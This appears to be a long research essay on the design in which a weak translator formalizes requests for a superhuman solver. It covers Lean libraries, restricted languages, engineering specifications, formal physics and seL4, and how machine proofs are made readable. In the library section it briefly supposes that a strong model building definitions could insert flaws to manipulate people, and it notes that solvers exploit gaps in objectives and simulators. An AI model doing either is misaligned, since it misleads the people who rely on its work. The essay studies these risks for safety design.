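A weak judge is more useful if its objections can be checked. In one statement that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand, the inverse of a product was supposed to equal the inverses multiplied in reverse order. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out that the Lean text kept them in the original order. Anyone can confirm the error by trying two elements for which the order of multiplication matters, and Lean can check the example.

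Lean can also show that an objection is wrong. GPT-5.2 rejected one translation because it had miscalculated a product of two permutations, and Lean computed the right answer. In nine cases, Lean proved that a translation GPT-5.2 had rejected was equivalent to one it had accepted. In a translator-and-solver system, the solver could run these checks, ideally under a standard like ACE's that prevents it from treating two unrelated true statements as equivalent.

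All of this reduces f, the share of faithful statements that the judge rejects. It doesn't reduce m, because an error that the judge misses produces no objection to check. Measuring m requires someone to read statements that the judge has accepted. If a reader who spots every error finds none in a random sample of 100 accepted statements, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all those accepted are wrong. To support the 0.1% figure, the reader would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

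## Can libraries and restricted languages replace intelligence in the translator?

A checker looks for mistakes the translator has already made. A weak translator would make fewer mistakes to begin with if it had less to decide. With a library of vetted definitions, it only has to choose definitions and combine them, and a restricted language makes some mistakes impossible to write.

Mathlib shows how much a library can simplify the job. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread, concerns the points where a function called zeta equals zero. Mathlib defines it like this:

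```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. To request a proof, a translator only has to write `theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis`. It doesn't have to exclude the zeros at negative even integers or define zeta where its usual formula, an infinite sum, has no value.

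Mathlib has no single definition for most requests, so the translator has to combine several. It can still drop a condition, or pick a definition with a fitting name but the wrong meaning. Erdős Problem 274 asks whether a group can be split into non-overlapping shifted copies of subgroups, all of different sizes. The Lean version in *Formal Conjectures* originally used Mathlib's `Partition`. But for subgroups, Mathlib's condition that the pieces cover the group only requires them to *generate* it. The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate all the whole numbers, because 3 − 2 = 1, yet neither set contains 5. Contributors corrected the Lean version by writing a new definition, with a comment explaining why `Partition` is unsuitable. Later translators can rely on that comment, but whoever made the correction had to know what Mathlib means by covering.

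### Languages with fewer mistakes to make

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system whose second version was AlphaProof's companion at the 2024 Olympiad, uses a language that can only describe geometric figures. The theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point looks like this:

```
a b c = triangle a b c; d = on_tline d b a c, on_tline d c a b ? perp a d b c
```

The part before the question mark constructs a triangle ABC and a point D such that DB is perpendicular to AC and DC is perpendicular to AB. The part after it is the goal, that AD is perpendicular to BC.

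The original language has no "for every", no "if … then" and no way to add a definition, so a translator can't confuse two quantifiers or define something that doesn't exist. A program can also draw the figure and measure whether the goal holds, which exposes most false statements before anyone looks for a proof. But some misformalizations go undetected. For example, if the translator writes `perp b d a c` as the goal when it is already an assumption, the goal is true in every drawing and a solver proves it immediately.

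The disadvantage of a restricted language is that it can't express many problems. *Gold-medalist performance in solving Olympiad geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi et al., 2025) reports that the original AlphaGeometry language covered 66% of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Adding moving objects and some equations, among other things, raised coverage to 88%. Each extension also gives the translator new ways to make mistakes.

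Translation can be hard even when the subject is small. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* describes a version of Euclid's geometry in Lean for which people had already built the basic notions, definitions and notation. With these in place, the best method translated 71.4% of the statements correctly.

Specialized languages also give a small model less to learn from. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* mentions Cedar, a language for access rules, and SMT-LIB, a language for constraint solvers. Neither has anything like Lean's collections of matching ordinary and formal text. The most comprehensive benchmark for protocols that coordinate several computers has only 54 formalized proofs, while MathForm-8B learned from 367,000 pairs of ordinary and formal text.

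Controlled natural languages restrict the English instead. Naproche, short for "natural proof checking", accepts mathematical text in a limited form of English. Fixed grammar rules turn each sentence into logic, and automatic provers then check the argument. In ordinary English, "every natural number is less than some prime number" could conceivably mean that one prime is larger than every number. In a controlled language, it always means that each number is less than some prime, which can be different for each number.

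Grammatical Framework, a programming language for writing grammars, makes such rules work in both directions. The grammar writer defines the possible meanings once, then adds rules for expressing them in each language. A program can use these rules to translate between controlled English and Lean. Pathak's *GFLean* (2024) uses Grammatical Framework to translate simple mathematical statements into Lean. A grammar can also generate as many matching pairs of controlled English and Lean statements as a small model needs for training.

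Rule-based translation suits the translator-and-solver design because developers can read every rule and the program has no model of people. But people don't naturally write in a controlled language, so either the user must learn one or a language model must rewrite the request. Poiroux and colleagues point out that conventional programs can translate constrained language, and use language models because ordinary mathematical text is unconstrained.

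If a model does the rewriting, it can still misunderstand, but it produces an English sentence that the user can read and correct. Fixed rules then govern the translation in both directions, so the grammar's translation back into English can't hide an error as a language model's might. However, every word in the grammar's vocabulary has to refer to the right definition. A rule that linked "odd coefficients" to the faulty definition in Formal Conjectures would repeat the mistake in every sentence that used the phrase.

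### Statements that people vetted in advance

A library helps most when it already contains the whole request. In 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found using Anthropic's Claude Fable. The conjecture says that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of first derivatives is a nonzero constant. Alpöge also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether complex coordinates can cover a six-dimensional sphere and fit together smoothly. *Formal Conjectures* already contained Lean statements of both problems, and formal proofs against those statements confirmed both results.

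In the third example, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had shown that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions. OpenAI claimed to have proved the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Both allow an outside force to push the fluid. For its Lean proof, OpenAI took the statement from Formal Conjectures and changed only details such as imports and notation.

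People had therefore settled the translation before the solver found its proof, and any other solver could have used the same statement.

The claim was still unsettled in November 2026. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had found that the Lean proof does not match OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably represents a solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved, but in late November Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven prize problems to have been solved.

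The vetted statement makes Hansen's finding less serious. If the statement in Formal Conjectures is faithful, the kernel has checked a proof of the real problem, whatever argument the paper contains. The mismatch still matters to someone who wants to understand *why* the equations break down.

However, vetting a statement doesn't determine which version of the problem people care about. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, that a fluid can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times noted that they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

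The alternative is for experts to check the formal statement after the solver has finished. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists then had to check that the Lean formalization, about a million lines long, matched the problem. They said they were satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

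Alpöge also claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that specialists had certified it, but the newspaper's other article found no outsider who had yet confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expressed the hypothesis. When a library already contains the statement, as Mathlib does here, a tool like comparator can do this check mechanically.

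All of these problems were famous long before an AI system worked on them, so experts had years to make the wording exact. The Clay Institute's official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, spells out its four versions. But people's own requests will rarely be in a library already. The coverage of Formal Conjectures is also uneven. Of its 7,559 statements, 4,689 carry a number theory label and 2,372 a combinatorics label, compared with 180 for algebraic geometry and 175 for quantum theory. Its contributors can state only what Mathlib can express, plus whatever they define themselves. They have written 251 files of these additions, on subjects including Turing machines, graph theory and several kinds of density.

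### Where the library runs out

Graduate textbooks contain many notions that Mathlib lacks. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) extracted about 52,000 definitions, theorems, examples, exercises and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks and recorded which definitions each item depends on. The best model correctly translated 16.7% of the definitions and 9.8% of the theorem statements, a category that includes examples and exercises. On about 700 items that depend on the longest chains of definitions, the best score was 2.6%.

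These scores are weak evidence about the best current systems. The models had 7 to 120 billion parameters, with no compiler and no way to search Mathlib. The judge was also unreliable, agreeing with people on only 80% of definitions and 75% of statements in a separate test. The decline with depth is more informative, since the same models and judge were used for both shallow and deep items. The models also got definitions right more often when they exist in Mathlib (27.9%) than when they don't (16.8%). (Both figures are above the overall 16.7%, so they evidently come from a different run.) Patel and colleagues suggest that the models had seen Mathlib in training, so this gap may reflect memory more than skill at using a library.

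Depth should matter because each layer of definitions is another chance for a mistake. Suppose, to invent a figure, that each layer has a 2% chance of containing a mistake, independently of the others. The median item in MathAtlas has 17 layers beneath it, which would all be correct 71% of the time. In textbooks on Lie algebra, where the average depth is about 50, the figure would be 36%. If Mathlib correctly supplies all but the top three layers, the chance rises to 94% in both cases.

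Small specialized translators may have particular trouble with missing definitions. In MathAtlas, the best model on theorem statements was an 8-billion-parameter specialist, ahead of gpt-oss-120b. But Patel and colleagues excluded such specialists from the definitions test because training on theorems had not taught them to write definitions.

RLM25, a benchmark by Poiroux and colleagues, tests translation when someone else has already written the definitions. It contains 619 pairs of ordinary-language and formal statements from six research-level Lean projects. Each model received either twelve worked examples from elsewhere or the part of the project's file that came before the statement. A model's score is the share of its translations that BEq+ could prove equivalent to the project's own.

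| What the model received | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | Llemma (7 billion) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples from elsewhere | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Project file without theorems or proofs | 6.6% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| Project file without proofs | 20.3% | 24.2% | 24.6% |
| Complete project file | 18.7% | 22.2% | 20.6% |

When given the right context, Llemma matched GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, but all three models were almost useless without that context. This is good evidence that a library can substitute for size in a translator.

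The project's definitions and other settings produced about two thirds of GPT-4o's gain, but only a third of Llama's. Llama improved most when it could also see the project's theorems. Poiroux and colleagues suggest that the theorems serve as examples of how to use the definitions. A library for a weak translator should therefore include many statements as well as definitions.

All three models date from 2023 or 2024. BEq+ misses about half of correct translations, so their true scores were probably higher. However, a theorem may resemble the one before it in the file, which lets a model succeed by copying. The context also came from the same project as the answer, so somebody had already picked out the relevant part of the library.

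Ordinary prose seems to be a poor substitute for formal context. In MathAtlas, adding the 500 tokens of textbook before an item lowered gpt-oss-120b's score on definitions from 16.7% to 15.2%. The two tests differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that a Lean file provides definitions the model can use directly, whereas the textbook provides more text to translate.

### Who builds the library for a new field?

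Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, turned a logic textbook into a Lean library without using Mathlib. The library has 4,076 definitions, theorems and other declarations for 341 textbook items. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did most of the work, but experts with graduate training in logic or programming languages also spent about six person-months on it, or roughly three working hours per item. The experts rewrote about 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

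One mistake was in the rule for proving that something holds for everything. If a proof shows that y has some property, and y is arbitrary, then everything has that property. The textbook states the condition that y must be arbitrary at the end of a long definition, and the AI agent left it out. Without it, one can start from "y is even" and conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the faulty definition. The agent noticed a problem only when it repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem, and it couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. An expert traced the failure to the missing condition.

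In other cases, agents that inherited a wrong definition worked around it and built further definitions on top, and the experts had to undo all of them. A mistake in a library can therefore take much more work to fix than a mistake in a single request.

Feng, Pu and colleagues also used the finished library to test 17 models. Each model received a passage of the textbook, the Lean definitions it depends on, and the names its answer had to use. The best models reproduced 20.3% of the items in a form that an automatic check could match to the reference. This check rejects some valid alternatives, so the true figure is probably higher. No model reached 10% when it had to formalize a whole subsection at once.

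A further experiment suggests that a bigger library can make choosing from it harder. The researchers added related but irrelevant declarations to the context, increasing its average length from about 360 lines to 1,380. Every model they tested this way did worse, although the items were no harder. A translator that draws on all of Mathlib needs some way to narrow the choice first.

However, the solver could build a large part of a new library. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 341 formal statements from advanced mathematics. Experts with at least a PhD wrote the statements and every definition needed to state them, and other experts reviewed the results. The agents had to prove the statements and build any missing supporting theory. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 281, and 73% of its proofs introduced new definitions.

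Nobody has to check that those new definitions are faithful, because they occur only inside the proof. Whatever they mean, the kernel checks that the proof establishes the experts' statement. Experts could therefore concentrate on the definitions in the statement and leave the rest to the solver. In Astra's successful proofs, supporting declarations made up 94% of the proof code.

Building a library thus moves much of the need for expertise from the translator to the people who write the library. They do the work once, before any requests arrive, and have time to test their definitions against known results. Every later request can use those definitions. This makes a library worthwhile for a field with settled ideas and many users.

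Relying on a library works less well at the frontier of research, where the right definitions may not be settled. Formal Conjectures keeps its additions separate from Mathlib partly because Mathlib's review and monthly releases take time, and because the Mathlib community may need a while to find the right abstractions for a new subject. Someone who needs an answer in such a field must wait for the library or use a translator that can write the definitions itself.

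A strong general model could help build the library faster, as it did for the logic textbook, but it would then influence every statement that uses its definitions, so experts would have to review them. The model would still have less opportunity to manipulate people than if it translated each request, because it would have to insert a flaw without knowing who would use the definition or what they would ask.

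## Does formalizing a scientific or engineering request take expert knowledge?

To formalize a request about the physical world, the translator has to define its terms and model the relevant part of the world. It also has to write an objective (what to make as large or small as possible) and list the constraints that every acceptable answer must meet.

Lean can check that a design meets every constraint on the list, but not that the list is complete. Completeness depends on how the world behaves and what the person making the request would object to, and the formal text contains neither. Formal versions of mathematical conjectures can leave out conditions too, but a reviewer can usually compare them with a published source. An engineer's request often has no such source, because the engineer expects the recipient to know most of the conditions already.

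### A bracket for an aircraft seat

Suppose an engineer asks for a bracket that fastens an aircraft seat to the floor. It should be as light as possible and hold 9 kN, roughly the weight of 900 kg. The simplest formal version treats the bracket as a straight strip of length L and cross-section A. Its material has density ρ and strength σ, the force per unit of area that it can bear. The solver must minimize the mass, ρLA, subject to σA ≥ F, where F is the load. Spare material only adds mass, so the best strip has A = F/σ exactly, and its mass is FLρ/σ. (The figures that follow are rounded, and the everyday load is invented.)

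If the translator leaves the length L free, the solver returns a strip of length zero. With L fixed at 10 cm and any material allowed, it returns a strand of carbon fibre that weighs less than a gram. The strand holds 9 kN in tension but buckles under the slightest compression, so the engineer rejects it and asks for aluminium. If, for simplicity, we still consider only tension, the solver picks a very strong aircraft alloy, which bears about 500 N/mm², and returns a strip with a cross-section of 18 mm² that weighs 5 g.

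The bracket can also fail by fatigue, because small loads, repeated often enough, can crack metal that would survive one large load. Suppose that ordinary use pulls on the bracket with 1.5 kN, and that polished samples of the alloy survive the required number of repetitions at 150 N/mm². If the translator copies this handbook figure, the new constraint has no effect, because it requires only 10 mm² and the strip already has 18 mm². An expert knows that cracks tend to start at the edge of a bolt hole, where the stress is about three times the average. That triples the necessary area to about 30 mm², so a load missing from the request determines the weight.

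Tolerances matter because the solver leaves no margin. If the strip measures 2 mm by 15 mm and the workshop cuts to within 0.1 mm, the smallest strip the workshop might deliver has an area of 28.3 mm², almost 6% less than the required 30 mm². A human designer's rough calculation would probably have left some slack by accident.

Corrosion changes the choice of alloy. In its strongest condition, this alloy can crack under a steady pull in damp, salty surroundings. A different heat treatment largely prevents this but reduces strength by 10% to 15%, so a solver maximizing strength per gram will always choose the vulnerable version. The translator also has to know that a cabin floor gets wet when passengers spill drinks.

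A solver that is free to choose the shape removes material wherever the stress is low, and may return closed cavities that no cutting tool can reach. A 3D printer could make some of these shapes, but printed surfaces are rougher and crack more easily, so the fatigue figure for polished metal no longer applies. Inspectors also need to find cracks before they become dangerous, and they can't see one that starts inside a cavity.

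Even the 9 kN figure needs an expert to check it. It probably comes from multiplying the mass of a seat and its occupant, about 100 kg, by the forward acceleration of nine times gravity that US rules prescribe for an emergency landing. The same rules multiply the load by 1.33 for the seat's attachment to the aircraft, which gives 12 kN. Newer types of seat must also pass a crash test with the floor rails twisted out of line, because floors buckle in real crashes. A bracket that is perfect for a level floor might snap in that test, and raising F would not necessarily prevent it.

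A careful layperson could have named the length and perhaps general wear. The effect of bolt holes is in textbooks and the factor of 1.33 is in the regulations, so a translator could look them up if it identified them as relevant. The spilled drinks are harder, because a person would have to connect a fact about passengers with a fact about heat treatment.

### Knowledge that experts don't write down

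The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a familiar face but can't say how, and a machinist may see that a part will warp without being able to state a rule for it. A translator model can't copy this tacit knowledge from a request or a handbook.

Builders of expert systems ran into this problem in the 1970s and 1980s. Their programs reasoned from rules that "knowledge engineers" extracted from specialists, mostly in interviews. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called this step the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. XCON, which configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, grew from several hundred rules to several thousand within a few years. It grew partly because the company kept adding products and partly because real orders exposed cases that nobody had described.

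Language models have an advantage over those programs because their training text includes manuals, accident reports and forum posts, where experts often mention things they would not think to say in an interview. But this breadth comes from training on a great deal of human text, and a weak translator is supposed to have less of that training. A small model that has learned to formalize competition problems may lack practical knowledge, such as knowledge about spilled drinks.

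Physicists who use Lean describe a similar bottleneck. In *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) write that the standards for a well-designed definition "currently live only in the heads of experienced contributors", so AI systems and new contributors cannot meet them until someone states them. These standards concern the design of formal libraries more than physics. But the physicists also think that the hardest part of formalizing physics is often working out what to formalize, because physics papers rarely separate definitions and assumptions from calculations.

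Automated search has a long record of meeting stated objectives in unintended ways. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that would tell a low tone from a high one. The final circuit did so, but some of the cells it needed had no wired path to the output and apparently acted through electrical side effects that a designer would normally exclude. The circuit worked less well elsewhere on the chip and at temperatures outside the range present during the search. Thompson's objective had not mentioned location or temperature. In a later experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillates, and the search produced a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

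### Formal physics and chemistry

Attempts to formalize physics show how a statement can compile and still contain no physics. Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *AxQM*, give the example of a particle that starts from rest and accelerates constantly. The task is to show that the distance it travels grows with the square of the time. Slightly shortened, a bad formalization is:

```
def distance (a t : ℝ) : ℝ := a * t ^ 2 / 2
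theorem distance_eq (a t : ℝ) : distance a t = a * t ^ 2 / 2 := rfl
```

The first line defines the distance as at²/2, and the second proves that it equals at²/2. A faithful version would treat the particle's position as an unknown function of time, assume that its second derivative is a and that position and speed start at zero, and then derive the formula. Yin and colleagues argue that physics is more prone to this error than mathematics. Physics texts often use the same words for a physical object and the mathematics that models it, and a proof assistant cannot check the step from one to the other, even in principle.

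Lean exposes missing assumptions that a proof needs, but it can miss others that the physics requires. In *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover*, Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022) formalized Langmuir's model of how gas molecules stick to a surface. The derivation divides by certain quantities, including the concentration of empty sites on the surface, so Lean required premises that those quantities are not zero. It did not require the concentration to be positive, because the algebra also works for negative values, even though they make no physical sense. If a translator reused these premises as the constraints of a design problem, the solver could return a surface with a negative concentration of empty sites.

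A related model, called BET after its authors' initials, lets the gas form many layers. It adds up two infinite series whose sums are finite only if x, in effect the relative pressure, is between 0 and 1. Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanBET* that the original 1938 derivation lacks this condition. Formalizing the derivation in Lean exposed the omission, because the proof fails without the condition.

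Other errors come from the order of "for every" and "there is". Boyle's law says that for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature, pressure times volume is a constant k. Bobbin and colleagues were careful to specify one k for all states of the gas. With the order reversed, each state could have its own k, and the statement would hold for anything with a pressure and a volume. Yin and colleagues found this mistake in a published benchmark for quantum algorithms. The English task was to show that an error f(m) shrinks like 1/m, meaning that one constant K satisfies f(m) ≤ K/m for every m. The Lean version let K depend on m, so choosing K = m·f(m) proves it immediately. Another task in the same benchmark was to prove what a quantum circuit does, but its Lean statement didn't construct the circuit and assumed the main part of the result.

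The physics literature contains such mistakes as well. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, checked a widely cited paper from 2006 on a popular extension of the standard theory of particles. In this model, the energy in a given direction k and at size s > 0 has the form

J₂(k)·s + J₄(k)·s².

The model is stable if its energy has a single lower bound across all directions and sizes. In a direction where J₄ is positive and J₂ is negative, the lowest energy is −J₂²/(4J₄). The 2006 condition in effect guarantees that every direction has a lowest energy, but those lowest energies can fall without limit if J₄ approaches zero fast enough from one direction to the next. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that a specific potential meets the 2006 condition but is unstable.

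Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later work, because it matters only on the border between stable and unstable potentials. A strong optimizer is more likely to end up on such a border, as it did with the bracket. A translator that copied the condition from the 2006 paper would therefore pass on an error that had done little harm when people used it. Tooby-Smith wrote and checked the definitions without extensive use of AI, so his result shows what an expert can do with a proof checker, not what a weak model can do.

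AI systems can already formalize a good deal of physics that experts have put into mathematical form. Yin and colleagues used them to formalize nearly all the formal content of a standard textbook on quantum computing, and released 1,019 of the resulting theorems as proof tasks. They first had to generalize part of Mathlib because it could not express a basic operation on systems with several parts. They also ask physicists to check whether the statements are faithful. Krippendorf and colleagues judge that AI is now very good at proofs but weaker at definitions. For example, it may define too narrow an object or add an assumption that makes the proof easier. This is the view of practitioners, two of whom help build such tools or libraries, and they expect the field to change dramatically again in 2027.

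### The assumptions behind a verified system

seL4 is the innermost part of an operating system, the program that controls access to memory and keeps other programs apart. (Such programs are also called kernels, but seL4 has nothing to do with Lean's.) It is a favourable case for formal specification, because people designed both the program and most of its surroundings. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C code. The team verified 7,500 of them with 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, and the whole project, including design and new research, took about 25 person-years. A superhuman solver might remove much of that proof work, but people would still have to decide what to prove and what to assume.

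seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the project's own assumptions. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor are correct, as are about 1,200 lines of code that start the system. It also assumes that the hardware follows its specification and stays within its operating conditions, and that devices able to write directly to memory are absent or well behaved.

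These assumptions are short, but seeing what they exclude takes expertise. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could flip bits in some ordinary memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. The assumption that hardware works as specified excludes such chips, but few readers would have thought of this problem beforehand. The confidentiality proof assumes that the model contains every channel through which information can leak. The developers know this is false, because programs can also leak information through the timing of their actions.

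The list may be incomplete in one place. The hardware's memory protection can affect how seL4 accesses its own memory. The developers use a simplified model of this, which they justify by proving certain conditions. But they warn that the machine-checked proof "doesn't force us to be complete at this point", so users must trust that the team found all the necessary conditions.

Specifications can also omit what users want. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, call this "a universal hazard for formal verification projects". They reduced the risk by proving further properties of the specification for their microkernel, seL4, such as that no program can change data without authorization. These proofs work like the test lemmas in Formal Conjectures, on a much larger scale. They have the same limit, because someone has to think of each property.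 The seL4 project still warns that users may expect behaviour that its proofs don't cover.

### Who or what else could supply the knowledge?

The person making the request may have the expert knowledge. A seat engineer could name most of the bracket's constraints, and the translator would only have to write them down correctly. But many people will ask for things outside their own field, and even experts can't list everything they know.

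The translator might get the missing details by asking the user, but only if it notices that something is missing. Even GPT-6 Astra usually failed to notice this when it judged textbook statements without their context. Engineering requests may differ, but a weaker translator can hardly be relied on to do better. For familiar products, experts could write a list of questions in advance that even a weak translator can work through, such as which loads repeat, which liquids reach the part, how the workshop will make it, and who will inspect it.

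The solver could also help bring out tacit knowledge by returning two very different designs that both satisfy the current constraints, so that the engineer can object to whatever looks wrong. People are often better at recognizing a fault than at listing requirements in advance. The translator would only have to formalize the objection, which is easier than anticipating it. However, this exposes only the faults that a person can see. The engineer would reject the carbon-fibre strand at a glance but could not tell by looking that a part had the wrong heat treatment.

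Standards put past experience into writing, and experts can formalize them once for everyone. The BET model, which chemists use to estimate the surface area of porous materials, shows how much this can help. Chemists choose a range of pressures and fit a line to the measurements in that range. Ugwuanyi and colleagues cite a study in which 61 laboratories analysed the same measurements. For some materials, the largest reported area was more than five times the smallest, although most participants said they had used the usual criteria for choosing the range. A request to calculate the area of a sample therefore had many possible formal versions.

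The study's organizers responded with BETSI, a program that tries every range, applies fixed criteria and breaks ties by rule. LeanBET is a version of BETSI with proofs that each step meets its formal specification. The two programs agree to machine precision on 18 of 19 sets of measurements and differ by 0.03% on the other. A weak translator could call such a program without choosing a range itself.

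The fixed procedure makes results repeatable but doesn't show that they are the true surface areas. BET assumes, for example, that all sites on the surface are alike, which is only roughly true of many materials. One criterion allows a mismatch of up to 20%, and no proof can show that 20% is the right figure. The proofs also concern exact real numbers, while the program calculates with rounded ones. According to *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (2025), which describes Lean programs for molecular energies, rounding errors are usually insignificant in molecular simulations but can matter at low precision or under extreme conditions. Someone has to recognize when a request falls outside the conditions for which a standard works. A superhuman solver's designs may often fall outside them, because standards reflect experience with conventional designs.

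Simulators let the translator use a world model that experts have built and tested, but the solver will exploit the simulator's errors. For instance, the simulated stress at a sharp inner corner depends on how finely the software divides up the shape. A coarse division understates the stress, so the solver may favour sharp corners because they appear stronger than they are. A weak translator can run the simulation, but it needs an expert's advice on which results to distrust.

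Physical prototypes are subject to every real constraint, including those nobody thought of. A workshop can build five brackets, pull on them until they break, and have an engineer add whatever constraint was missing. This works even with a very weak translator if failures do little harm and appear soon. Fatigue and corrosion can take years to appear. Engineers speed up the tests with larger loads or salt spray, but they have to suspect a problem before they can choose a test to reveal it. Thompson's circuit passed its test on the chip where it evolved, but that test couldn't show whether it would work on other chips.

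In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining an explicit mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Experts could read the model, criticize it and compare its predictions with experiments. This is better than leaving the assumptions inside a neural network, but somebody still has to write the model.

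The difficulty of formalizing a request depends on how much of the world the specification involves. Tegmark and Omohundro, who proposed a similar programme a year earlier, imagine DNA synthesis machines that will not run without a proof of safety. Proving that a new virus is harmless to people would require a formal model of much of human biology. They want an artificial general intelligence to help the people who write specifications ensure that nothing desirable is left out, which is the hardest part of the translator's job.

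A weak translator could manage with a cruder world model if the model is conservative. The model could allow a wide range of temperatures and loads instead of predicting exact values, and the bracket would have to work across the whole range. The bracket would then be heavier than necessary, and if the ranges are too wide, no design may qualify. Wide ranges protect against uncertainty about the quantities in the model, but if it has no variable for moisture, they will not necessarily protect the bracket from a spilled drink.

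## How capable must a model be to explain a superhuman answer?

After the solver returns an answer, the translator must put it into plain language. How capable it must be depends on what the person wants. A railway engineer may only want assurance that the signalling program is correct and instructions for using it. A mathematician usually also wants to understand why a theorem holds.

People may not need an explanation to be sure that a result is true. OpenAI's written proof about Yang–Mills theory runs to 1,147 pages, according to Hindustan Times, but if the Lean statement is faithful and the kernel has accepted the proof, nobody has to read them to know that the result is true. Reassurance from a language model adds nothing to the kernel's check, however strong the model is.

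Most of the instructions, such as the signalling program's assumption that the brakes work, are already in the formal statement. The translator wrote that statement, so it should usually be able to put such conditions back into words. But the statement leaves out some of what a user needs to know. For example, one result that OpenAI released in October 2026 is a way to multiply large tables of numbers that is faster in theory. thezvi quotes commentators who had found no case where it is faster in practice. A translator that reported only the theorem would not tell a programmer this.

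Mathematicians can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. Another claimed result in the same release is that the zeta function from the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a whole strip of the complex plane. Earlier theorems had covered only a region that keeps getting thinner. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reported that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University thought this would win a human a Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour. The theorem's importance is clear from its statement, and if it is correct, other people can build on it.

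Understanding why an answer holds is much more demanding.

### Who made a machine proof readable?

Several people and two AI systems helped make Aristotle's Lean proof of Erdős Problem 728 readable. Boris Alexeev first ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it. Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then used ChatGPT to extract an ordinary mathematical argument from the Lean file. ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the text. Sothanaphan rewrote parts of it and checked all of it by hand, to the standard he would apply to a journal submission. He included a table that matches his 14 main lemmas, or intermediate results, to the Lean code.

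The resulting explanation is short. The problem comes down to finding whole numbers m and k for which one product of factorials divides another, and the hard part is to show that (2m)!/(m!·m!) contains enough factors of every prime. By Kummer's theorem, a prime p divides this number as many times as there are carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For m = 5, the binary sum 101 + 101 has two carries, and 10!/(5!·5!) = 252 is divisible by 2 exactly twice. The proof therefore uses an m that produces many carries for every small prime at once, and for which none of m + 1, …, m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Counting shows that the unsuitable values are too few to fill the range from M to 2M when M is large, so a suitable m exists.

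Someone who understands this can go beyond the theorem that the kernel checked. The mathematician Terence Tao observed that the same argument works for much larger gaps, up to e raised to a small multiple of √(log n), while the theorem covers only multiples of log n. Sothanaphan also extracted a general theorem that settles Erdős Problems 729 and 401. AI systems had already solved both by themselves, but the write-up shows that one idea is enough for all three problems.

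None of this shows that a weak translator would be enough. ChatGPT was already a strong general model, and a capable person was correcting it. Aristotle also started from an argument in ordinary prose, and the Lean file still contains names such as `lemma_forced_carries_smallp`, which hint at what each step is for. A solver that had never seen human language would not choose such names.

However, an explainer may not need to match the solver. The 728 proof used familiar ideas, and the mathematician Carl Pomerance reached similar results by adapting an older argument of his own. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, digests and simplifies AI proofs. He considers the AI systems clearly better at mathematics than he is, but says his final proofs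 are simpler, more general and easier to read than theirs.

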